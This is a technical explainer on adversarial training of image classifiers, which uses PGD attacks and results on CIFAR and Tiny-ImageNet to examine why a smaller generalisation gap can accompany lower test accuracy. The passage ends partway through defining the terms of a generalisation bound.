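# Adversarial training, the generalisation gap and test accuracy

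## Adversarial training and the gaps between training and test results

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each image in the way that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered image instead of the original. Networks trained this way classify maliciously altered images far more accurately than ordinary networks do, but they also tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images.

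A more robust network can have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy and still make more mistakes on new images. In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) trained networks of one design on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Their ordinary network scored about 16 percentage points better on its training photographs than on new ones, while their most robust network scored only about 3 points better. A small gap normally suggests that what a network has learned carries over to new images, but the most robust network classified only 57.4% of the new photographs correctly, compared with 63.4% for the ordinary one.

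### Classifiers, losses and datasets

The image classifiers discussed here are neural networks that take in pixel values, return one score per class, and choose the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and a loss function turns those probabilities into a single number that is larger when the network does worse. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.9 for a probability of 0.4, and 6.9 for a probability of 0.001.

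Error is cruder than loss because it only records whether the top-scoring class was correct. With ten classes, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and a wrong class 0.5 makes one error, and so does a network that gives the correct class 0.001. The second network's loss on that image is more than seven times the first's.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss on a training set of labelled images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this one batch of images at a time. For each batch, it computes how the loss changes with each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The test set contains other images from the same source that are not used to adjust the weights. Clean error is the share of unaltered images in either set that the network misclassifies, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies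 correctly.

Much of the evidence comes from three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, at 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same resolution and the same total of 60,000 images, but its 100 classes have only 500 training images and 100 test images each. Tiny-ImageNet uses 200 of the 1,000 classes in the much larger ImageNet collection, with 500 training images and 50 validation images per class at 64 by 64 pixels. The validation images commonly serve as the test set. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, 99% on CIFAR-100 and 99.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. A network with spare capacity on CIFAR-10 may have no spare capacity on the other two, which considerably affects how the gaps behave.

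### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, within a fixed limit ε, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of the change. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If ε = 8/255, a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. A change of 8 is about 3% of the full range, and a person usually would not notice it. But the attacker may change every value at once, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels in three colours).

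Some experiments use the ℓ2 norm instead, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Limits in the two norms cannot be compared directly. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, whereas a common ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

Adversarial training builds the attacker into the training objective. In the form that Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, write down for a training set of *n* images, the problem is

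$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *xᵢ* is an image, *yᵢ* its correct label, *δᵢ* the change to the image, *θ* the network's weights, *f* the network and *ℓ* the loss. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the permitted change that makes the loss on this image as high as possible. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low despite these changes. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training.

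The min-max idea was already around in 2015, according to the survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*. What made it the standard recipe was the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who showed that a fairly simple algorithm could handle the inner problem well enough for training to succeed. The algorithm is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Under the ℓ∞ norm each of its steps is

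$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection that puts the image back inside the limit. One round of adversarial training on a batch of images then goes like this:

1. Start each image at a random point within ε of the original.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each value would raise or lower the loss.
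3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: set any value that has gone past the limit back to the limit, and keep all values within the legal pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the loss on the attacked images and take one SGD step on the weights to lower it.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, all on the 0–255 scale. Wen and colleagues used ten steps of size 2 and trained separate networks at ε = 4, 8 and 16. In every case the steps could add up to more than ε, so the projection is needed to enforce the limit. The value of ε used to make the training examples is called the training radius, and experimenters raise it to make a network more robust.

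Step 6 treats the attacked images as ordinary training data. It is not obvious that this lowers the min-max objective, because the worst change to each image shifts as the weights shift. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions, the gradient taken at the worst case gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues concede both points, and rely on the observation that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in their runs. Every weight update needs several extra passes through the network, and Bai and colleagues put the computation at 3 to 30 times that of ordinary training.

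### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit. Researchers cannot check every permitted change to an image, so they estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack makes this estimate too high.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD was a strong attack. When they ran it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find much higher losses. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack.

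PGD can fail badly on other networks, as Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two causes are the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the loss becomes zero and PGD has no direction to move in. The network then looks robust only because it is very confident.

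Their replacement, AutoAttack, is a stronger test than PGD alone because it runs four different attacks with settings fixed in advance and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the overall scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients.

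Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model dropped from 66.9% to 26.9%. The model of Mądry and colleagues dropped only from 47.0% to 44.0%, which suggests that adversarial training was sound but many of the claimed improvements on it were not. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a definitive one. It has since become the standard test, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

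A robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack and the set of images it was computed over. Wen and colleagues attack only the images that a network already classified correctly and report the share it still classifies correctly, so their PGD percentages look higher than figures computed over a whole test set.

### Four quantities called a generalisation gap

Much of the confusion about robust networks and generalisation comes from terminology. Papers use "generalisation gap", or a very similar term, for at least four quantities, each the difference between two results.

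| Quantity | What it compares | Networks | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error gap | Clean test error minus clean training error | One | Unaltered |
| Loss gap | Average test loss minus average training loss | One | Unaltered |
| Robust gap | Robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set | One | Attacked |
| Accuracy cost | Clean test accuracy of an ordinary network minus that of a robust one | Two | Unaltered, test set only |

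Yu and colleagues use "generalisation gap" for the difference between clean training and test error. Wen and colleagues use it for the loss gap, though they also report the error gap. Bai and colleagues use it for the robust gap, which is often very large. An adversarially trained network can do much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images.

The drop in accuracy differs from the other gaps because it involves no training results. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a drop of about 8 percentage points. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study the same comparison in terms of loss, and in the text they more carefully call it the "cross generalization gap". They prove, for some simple models, that a robust classifier can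 fall further behind an ordinary one on test data as the training set grows. Despite what the title may suggest, this is not evidence that the gap between the robust classifier's own training and test results grows.

The error gap and the loss gap can move in opposite directions. If a network becomes less confident in its wrong predictions but makes just as many of them, its test loss falls while its test error stays the same. On CIFAR-10, Wen and colleagues found that the loss gap shrank and the error gap rose slightly as the training radius grew.

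### How a smaller gap can go with more errors

For the error gap, the oddity on Tiny-ImageNet comes down to arithmetic. By definition,

$$\text{test error} = \text{training error} + \text{error gap}$$

Test error is training error plus the error gap. A robust network with a smaller gap than an ordinary network therefore makes more test errors exactly when the increase in training error exceeds the decrease in the gap. On Tiny-ImageNet, training error was about 18 points higher and the gap about 12 points smaller, so test error was about 6 points higher.

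A classifier can have no gap between its training and test error and still be useless. If the training and test sets each contain ten classes of equal size, a classifier that answers "cat" for every image is wrong on 90% of both sets, so its error gap is zero. It is also impossible to fool, in the sense that no change to an image will alter its answer. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks gave an accurate classifier.

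The identity is less informative when a network fits its training set almost perfectly, a point that *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) makes about deep learning in general. Training error is then close to zero, so the gap nearly equals the test error, and of two such networks, the one with the smaller error gap must make fewer test errors. The combination found on Tiny-ImageNet can only arise where the robust network fails to fit a good part of even the clean training images. The identity also does not connect the loss gap to test error. Test loss equals training loss plus the loss gap, but a fall in either of them does not determine how many images the network misclassifies.

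Training error rises because adversarial training acts as a form of regularisation, that is, a restriction on what the network can fit. The familiar forms add a penalty to the loss, for instance on large weights. Adversarial training instead requires the network to give the right answer throughout a small box around each training image. This rules out any classifier whose decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes from one class to another, cuts through one of the boxes. With fewer classifiers available, the network is less able to memorise accidents of the training set, which tends to shrink the gap. But the restriction may also rule out the classifiers that best fit the real pattern. Statisticians call this trading higher bias for lower variance, and Wen and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the trade badly because it rules out the wrong classifiers.

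The restriction limits small networks more than large ones. Mądry and colleagues point out that a boundary that must go around boxes is more complicated than one that only has to separate points, so a robust classifier needs more capacity than an ordinary one for the same images. When they widened their networks, the loss on attacked training images fell. A large enough network can satisfy the restriction on nearly every training image, in which case its mistakes on the test set can't be explained by higher training error.

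## Smaller gaps and higher test error on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet

Wen and colleagues found that test accuracy fell on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but for different reasons. Their CIFAR-10 networks had capacity to spare and classified about 96% or more of the training images correctly at every training radius. Their Tiny-ImageNet networks had no spare capacity, and even the ordinary one misclassified a fifth of the training images. The most robust one misclassified nearly two fifths.

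### The networks and their training

Wen and colleagues used ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These residual networks have 56 and 110 layers, and each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. For Tiny-ImageNet, they used a 50-layer wide residual network.

The training differed between the datasets in more than the images:

| | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
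|---|---|---|
| Passes over the training set | 200 | 90 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Batch normalisation | No | Yes |
| Random changes to training images | Shift by up to 4 pixels, mirror image | Crops of varying size and shape |
| Training radii | 4, 8 and 16/255 | 0, 4, 8 and 16/255 |

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of each batch. Most modern image classifiers use it, but Wen and colleagues left it out of the CIFAR networks because they wanted to control the size of the weight matrices directly in a related experiment. They do not mention weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in adversarial training.

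The training attack was PGD with ten steps of 2/255 at every radius. Only Tiny-ImageNet has results for an ordinary network, at radius 0.

### Results at each training radius

Accuracies in the table are percentages, and the error gap is in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Training radius | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Error gap | Test loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
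| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 4/255 | 99.51 | 88.86 | 10.65 | 0.683 | 0.669 |
| | 8/255 | 98.45 | 87.51 | 10.94 | 0.649 | 0.606 |
| | 16/255 | 95.97 | 84.89 | 11.08 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4/255 | 99.95 | 89.20 | 10.75 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| | 8/255 | 99.62 | 87.09 | 12.53 | 0.813 | 0.803 |
| | 16/255 | 98.42 | 85.02 | 13.40 | 0.729 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 4/255 | 88.73 | 61.31 | 27.42 | 2.063 | 1.706 |
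| | 8/255 | 86.97 | 60.87 | 26.10 | 2.106 | 1.693 |
| | 16/255 | 82.17 | 59.43 | 22.74 | 1.978 | 1.408 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 4/255 | 96.91 | 61.48 | 35.43 | 2.645 | 2.547 |
| | 8/255 | 94.55 | 61.26 | 33.29 | 2.413 | 2.241 |
| | 16/255 | 90.90 | 59.56 | 31.34 | 2.323 | 2.045 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, wide ResNet | 0 | 79.12 | 63.43 | 15.69 | 1.561 | 0.687 |
| | 4/255 | 73.71 | 62.09 | 11.62 | 1.637 | 0.557 |
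| | 8/255 | 66.17 | 61.09 | 5.08 | 1.689 | 0.305 |
| | 16/255 | 60.73 | 57.36 | 3.37 | 1.806 | 0.165 |

Every increase in the training radius lowered test accuracy and shrank the loss gap, for all five combinations of dataset and network. The error gap shrank on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet but grew on CIFAR-10.

### Where the extra test errors came from

Test error is training error plus the error gap, so any change in test error is the sum of the changes in those two. The next table gives both changes for three of the networks, from the smallest to the largest radius available for each.

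| | Training error | Error gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, radius 0 to 16/255 | 20.88 → 39.27 (+18.39) | 15.69 → 3.37 (−12.32) | 36.57 → 42.64 (+6.07) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56, radius 4 to 16/255 | 11.27 → 17.83 (+6.56) | 27.42 → 22.74 (−4.68) | 38.69 → 40.57 (+1.88) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56, radius 4 to 16/255 | 0.49 → 4.03 (+3.54) | 10.65 → 11.08 (+0.43) | 11.14 → 15.11 (+3.97) |

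On Tiny-ImageNet, the smaller generalisation gap offset two thirds of the overall rise in training error, but much less of the rise at the largest radius. Between radius 4/255 and 8/255, training error rose by 7.54 points and the gap fell by 6.54, so test error rose by only 1 point. Between 8/255 and 16/255, training error rose by 5.44 points, but the gap was already down to about 5 points and fell by only 1.71. Test error therefore rose by 3.73 points, more than over the two earlier increases in radius combined.

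On CIFAR-100, the smaller gap offset about 70% of the rise in training error. The two networks also show that the size of the gap can be a poor guide to test accuracy. At radius 4/255, ResNet-110's training accuracy was 8 percentage points higher than ResNet-56's, but its test accuracy was only 0.17 points higher, so its error gap was about 8 points larger.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased both the training error and the generalisation gap. With ResNet-56, most of the rise in test error came from the rise in training error. With ResNet-110, training error rose by 1.53 points and the gap by 2.65, so nearly two thirds of the 4.18-point rise in test error came from the gap. The larger network still fitted almost all the training images but lost about as much test accuracy as the smaller one. Wen and colleagues attribute the growing gap to spare capacity, since a network that can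 memorise its training images can usually also memorise slightly altered copies of them.

### Loss and error disagree on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the gap is smaller only for loss. As the radius increased from 4/255 to 16/255, ResNet-56's loss gap fell from 0.669 to 0.545, while its error gap rose from 10.65 to 11.08 points. Training loss rose by 0.091 and test loss fell by 0.033, even though the network made about a third more mistakes on the test images.

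Robust networks are less confident, so each wrong answer tends to add less to the loss. Wen and colleagues argue that the loss gap measures generalisation on CIFAR-10 more faithfully because, unlike the error gap, it takes confidence into account. That is reasonable for someone who uses the network's probabilities, but the error gap is more relevant to someone who only counts mistakes, and here it shows no sign of improved generalisation.

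The effect on test loss depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, test loss fell overall for both networks, though ResNet-56's rose slightly first. On Tiny-ImageNet, it rose with each increase in radius, from 1.561 for the ordinary network to 1.806 at radius 16/255. The loss gap still shrank because training loss rose about three times as much. Wen and colleagues suggest that Tiny-ImageNet is so much harder that the restriction hurts performance even as measured by loss.

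### The same experiment with a one-step attack

Wen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiments using ResNet-56 and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which replaces PGD's ten small steps with a single large one. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 89.32% at radius 4/255 to 82.83% at 16/255, and the loss gap fell from 0.429 to 0.385. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell from 62.01% to 56.30%, and the loss gap fell from 1.307 to 0.975.

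They call these results consistent with the PGD runs, which is true of test accuracy and the loss gap but not of test loss. On CIFAR-10, test loss rose from 0.467 to 0.637 under FGSM training, whereas it had fallen slightly under PGD training. The loss gap shrank only because training loss rose even more. They plot training error for the FGSM runs but do not give exact figures, so the error gap cannot be compared precisely with that of the PGD runs.

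It is also unclear how robust these networks were. Training against a one-step attack can fail because the network may learn to make that single step ineffective while remaining easy to fool with several smaller ones. Wen and colleagues note that FGSM-trained networks can have no defence against PGD, but they do not report PGD accuracy for theirs. The runs therefore show that another kind of altered training image has a similar effect on accuracy and the loss gap, but they add little evidence about robustness.

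### What the experiments leave open

The CIFAR results compare robust networks only with other robust networks. The tables include no ResNet-56 or ResNet-110 trained in the ordinary way, so readers can't calculate from them how much adversarial training reduced accuracy, or tell directly whether it shrank the gap compared with ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training probably did not make the error gap smaller than it would have been with ordinary training. An error gap can't be larger than the test error, because training error can't be negative. Any ordinarily trained network with a test accuracy above 89.35% therefore has a smaller error gap than ResNet-56 had at radius 4/255. Such networks usually exceed that accuracy easily. *MMA Training* (2018), which proposes another form of adversarial training and compares it with PGD training, reports 94.92% for an ordinarily trained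 wide residual network. An ordinarily trained version of Wen and colleagues' network might have been less accurate without batch normalisation, but it would have had to be much less accurate to reverse the comparison.

The training accuracies are also uncertain. Wen and colleagues describe their subject as the risk on natural data, which implies that they measured training accuracy on images without adversarial changes, but they do not say whether they measured it before or after random cropping. This could matter a good deal on Tiny-ImageNet, where a random crop may cut away much of the object. If they used cropped images, the networks probably fit the original training images better than the reported accuracies indicate, and the true error gaps are larger. Cropping and the short training schedule may also partly explain why the ordinary network reached only 79.12% on its training set. None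 of this affects the test accuracies.

Wen and colleagues do not mention repeated runs either, so small differences in their results may be unreliable. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 85%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 0.36 points. Training from different random initial weights adds more variation. In *MMA Training*, pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed had clean accuracies up to about 1 point apart. The 0.43-point rise in ResNet-56's error gap on CIFAR-10 could easily be noise. The 2.65-point rise for ResNet-110 and the 12-point fall on Tiny-ImageNet are harder to dismiss.

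### Counting robust accuracy over all test images

Wen and colleagues tested the robustness of all their networks with the same PGD attack, which took ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. They did not test the networks trained at 16/255 against attacks of that size.

The published figure counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. This inflates the results of less accurate networks most, because more of the difficult images are excluded. Multiplying the figure by clean test accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the published figure from 41.20% to 53.12%, or nearly 12 points. The share of all test images rose from 25.2% to 30.5%, or about 5 points.

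The corrected figures for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 are still surprisingly high. The table compares them with figures for the PGD-trained networks in *MMA Training*, which were attacked with the same limit of 8/255.

| Training radius | Wen and colleagues, as published (%) | Wen and colleagues, all test images (%) | *MMA Training*, all test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.92 | 58.6 | 33.5 |
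| 8/255 | 65.24 | 57.1 | 46.5 |
| 16/255 | 72.16 | 61.3 | 46.2 |

The attack in *MMA Training* was stronger. It ran PGD ten times on each image, with 100 steps per run, and used two loss functions. But a longer attack does not always find many more errors. On the public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 45.21% under ten runs of 20 steps and 44.70% under ten runs of 100 steps. A difference of 25 points at radius 4/255 is hard to explain by the number of steps alone.

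Wen and colleagues judged their networks about as robust as those of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison is shaky because Mądry and colleagues counted all the test images. Wen and colleagues also report results only for PGD. AutoAttack would be a better check, especially since PGD can fail on very confident networks.

### Clean accuracy at radius 16/255

Clean accuracy at the largest training radius is also unusually high. ResNet-56 classified 84.89% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly after training at 16/255, only about 4 percentage points less than at 4/255. Other papers found a much steeper fall. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) trained networks at 8/255 and 16/255 with PGD and with three variants of adversarial training. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's output. AWP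 adversarially alters the weights as well as the images, and FAT (friendly adversarial training) stops some attacks early.

| Source | Training method | Clean accuracy at 4/255 (%) | At 8/255 (%) | At 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | PGD, ResNet-56 | 88.86 | 87.51 | 84.89 |
| Wen and colleagues | PGD, ResNet-110 | 89.20 | 87.09 | 85.02 |
| *MMA Training* | PGD, wide ResNet | 90.44 | 85.14 | 68.86 |
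| Addepalli and colleagues | PGD | – | 81.12 | 64.93 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | TRADES | – | 80.53 | 75.30 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | AWP | – | 80.47 | 71.63 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | FAT | – | 84.36 | 75.27 |

At a radius of 4/255, ResNet-56 was slightly less accurate than the wide network in *MMA Training*. At 16/255, it was 16 points more accurate than that network and 20 points more accurate than the PGD network of Addepalli and colleagues. ResNet-56 being a generally better network would not explain this pattern, because it should then have been ahead at 4/255 too.

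A steep fall is to be expected because a change of 16/255, unlike one of 8/255, can make a CIFAR-10 image look partly like another class. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that begins to resemble a deer. PGD training still trains the network to classify this image as a frog, which conflicts with what the network has to learn about actual deer and lowers clean accuracy.

Training itself is also difficult at such radii. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that the training loss does not fall when adversarial training starts from scratch at a large radius. Starting from a CIFAR-10 network already trained at 8/255 made training at 16/255 possible. In *MMA Training*, PGD training from scratch still worked at 20/255, with a clean accuracy of 61.06%, but at 24/255 the network's accuracy was little better than chance. Wen and colleagues do not mention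 a special starting point, yet their ResNet-56 trained at 16/255 classified 96% of the clean training images correctly.

One possible explanation is that their training attack was weaker than its radius suggests. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20/255. That is enough to cross the whole permitted range at radius 8/255, which is 16/255 wide, but not at radius 16/255, where the range is 32/255 wide. If the random starting points are spread evenly over the wider range, 37.5% of the values start too far from the more harmful end to reach it, even if the gradient points the same way at every step. *MMA Training* and Yu and colleagues avoid this by making each of the ten steps a quarter of the training radius.

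The step size probably explains only part of the difference. Under the same assumptions, the average pixel value would still end up about 14/255 from its original value in the harmful direction. *MMA Training* reports a clean accuracy of 77.86% at a radius of 12/255, 7 points below Wen and colleagues' network at the larger radius of 16/255. FAT, which deliberately weakens the training attack, reached 75.27%.

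Other details of training could contribute. For *MMA Training*, the researchers saved several versions of each network during training and kept the one that was hardest to fool on held-out images, which may have favoured robustness over clean accuracy. Wen and colleagues describe no such selection, and their CIFAR networks had no batch normalisation. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that well-known implementations differ in their weight decay, in the random start of the attack and in how batch normalisation behaves during the attack. Two papers had reported very different robust accuracy for PGD training, which prompted that comparison. Such details can matter, but there is no direct evidence that they account for 16 points of clean accuracy.

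A weaker training attack also doesn't explain why robust accuracy was so high. It should raise a network's accuracy on clean images and lower its robust accuracy, but Wen and colleagues' networks had higher clean and robust accuracy than the PGD networks in *MMA Training* at 8/255 and 16/255. Perhaps both their training attack and their test attack were less effective than the stated settings imply. Settling this would require their code or a new evaluation of the same networks with AutoAttack.

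The doubt affects the size of the effects more than their direction. On CIFAR-10, increasing the radius from 4/255 to 16/255 added 4 points of test error in Wen and colleagues' experiment and nearly 22 points in *MMA Training*. The Tiny-ImageNet network trained with the same ten steps of 2/255, so its 57.36% may also be higher than it would have been with a full-strength attack at 16/255. Whatever the attack's effective strength, training error on Tiny-ImageNet rose with each increase in radius while the error gap shrank, and test accuracy fell.

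## How lower confidence shrinks the loss gap and adds errors

A network that becomes less sure of all its answers can have a smaller loss gap and still make more mistakes. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why the loss gap shrank and test accuracy fell every time they raised the training radius. Their explanation is a chain of four steps:

1. Adversarial training evens out how strongly each layer of the network amplifies changes in different directions.
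2. A change to the image then has less effect on the features, the values that the network computes in its intermediate layers.
3. The class scores move closer together, so the margins crowd around zero.
4. Attacks flip fewer answers, but more unaltered test images end up slightly on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

Their measurements support the individual observations better than the claim that each one causes the next.

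### Singular values and changes inside the network

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks an input along certain perpendicular directions. A simple example is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix triples a change of (1, 0) to (3, 0) but leaves a change of (0, 1) as it was. Any other change of length 1 ends up with a length between 1 and 3. For example, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.8, 0.8), which has a length of about 1.97. The singular values are 3 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can choose the direction of the change will choose the one that the matrix triples.

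A smaller spread only helps if the singular values do not rise much overall. If both singular values were 2, their standard deviation would be zero and the attacker could only double a change. The standard deviation would also be zero if both were 5, but the matrix would then amplify every change more than before. Wen and colleagues report the standard deviation but not the average.

Real layers also apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For a given image, this amounts to setting some rows of the matrix to zero. The singular values of the full matrix limit those of the rows that remain, so Wen and colleagues treat the singular values of the weights as a guide to how the whole network passes on a change.

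They compared ResNet-56 networks trained at radius 4/255 and 16/255, layer by layer. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation fell in 41 layers and rose in 14 at the larger radius, judging by the totals and averages they give. The decreases added up to 4.75, or 0.116 per layer, and the increases to 0.44, or 0.031 per layer.

On CIFAR-100, the decreases added up to 3.75 over 39 layers. The reported total for the increases is probably a misprint, because it matches the CIFAR-10 total to four decimal places and does not fit the reported average of 0.110. If the average is right and the other 16 layers all increased, the total would be about 1.8. The decreases would then total about twice as much as the increases, rather than nearly nine times as much.

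Wen and colleagues also measured how much an attack raised the loss on test images:

| Dataset | Attack limit | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| | 2/255 | 0.059 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| | 4/255 | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.089 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| | 2/255 | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.073 |
| | 4/255 | 0.187 | 0.156 | 0.136 |

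Under the strongest of these attacks, the average rise in loss on CIFAR-10 was a third smaller at the largest training radius than at the smallest. On CIFAR-100, it was about a quarter smaller. The rise varied so much between images that its standard deviation was larger than the average in every case. Wen and colleagues attribute this to misclassified images, whose loss changes much more.

### Margins crowd around zero

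The margin is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class, so it is negative when the network is wrong. Wen and colleagues found that the test margins on both CIFAR datasets clustered more tightly around zero as the training radius grew. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, where the spread of the singular values also fell less. Networks trained with the one-step FGSM attack showed the same patterns.

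On CIFAR-10, the training margins clustered just above zero. The network still classified nearly all the training images correctly, but by small margins, which is how training accuracy can stay high while training loss rises. On CIFAR-100, the training margins were distributed more symmetrically, much like the test margins.

Shrinking margins towards zero does not by itself create errors. If a network halved every margin, none would change sign. For accuracy to fall, some images must lose more of their margin than others and end up with a negative one.

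Wen and colleagues conjecture that this happens because, in the intermediate layers, the changes that adversarial noise causes closely resemble the differences between classes, so the network smooths out both. They leave the conjecture for future work. To illustrate with the two-by-two example, suppose two similar classes differ mainly in the direction that the matrix triples. Lowering that factor from 3 to 2 weakens an attack in this direction by a third, but also brings the two classes a third closer together. Other details of an image can then more easily lead to the wrong classification.

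### Loss and error in two invented networks

Suppose network A is very confident and network B is less so. The table gives the probability that each network assigns to the correct class.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Training images classified correctly | 100%, at 0.999 | 98%, at 0.9 |
| Training images misclassified | None | 2%, at 0.4 |
| Test images classified correctly | 90%, at 0.99 | 85%, at 0.85 |
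| Test images misclassified | 10%, at 0.001 | 15%, at 0.3 |
| Training loss | 0.001 | 0.122 |
| Test loss | 0.700 | 0.319 |
| Loss gap | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Test error | 10% | 15% |
| Error gap | 10 points | 13 points |

The test losses come from

$$\text{A: } 0.9\times0.010+0.1\times6.908=0.700\qquad \text{B: } 0.85\times0.163+0.15\times1.204=0.319$$

Network B makes 1.5 times as many mistakes as network A, but its loss on each one is 1.2 instead of 6.9. Nearly all of network A's test loss comes from the tenth of the test images that it gets badly wrong. Network B also has a higher training loss, because it has lower confidence on the training images that it classifies correctly. The lower loss per mistake and the higher training loss both shrink the loss gap, even though the error gap grows.

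ResNet-56 showed the same combination on CIFAR-10 between radius 4/255 and 16/255, but to a much smaller degree. On most test images, it still gave the correct class a probability close to 0 or 1, though somewhat more of the probabilities fell in the middle at larger radii. Unlike in the invented example, the loss gap shrank mostly because training loss rose.

### The generalisation bound

Wen and colleagues chose to study margins and singular values because both appear in a theorem they proved. It gives an upper limit on the gap between a robust network's loss on new images and its loss on the training images:

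$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \max\Big\{0,\ 1-\frac{u_{\min}}{\gamma}\Big\}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2)\,C^{k}}{r^{k}\,m}+\frac{2\log(1/\eta)}{m}}$$

$$u_{\min}=\min_{y\neq\hat y}\lVert w_y-w_{\hat y}\rVert_2\ \cdot\ \prod_{i=1}^{L-1}\sigma^{i}_{\min}\ \cdot\ v_{\min}$$

The terms are as follows:

- The gap is the difference in ramp loss, not cross-entropy. Ramp loss is 1 for every wrong answer. For right answers, it falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ, and stays at 0 beyond that.
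- *r* is the radius of a set of balls that together cover the region of image space where real images lie. It may not exceed the distance within which the network is robust.
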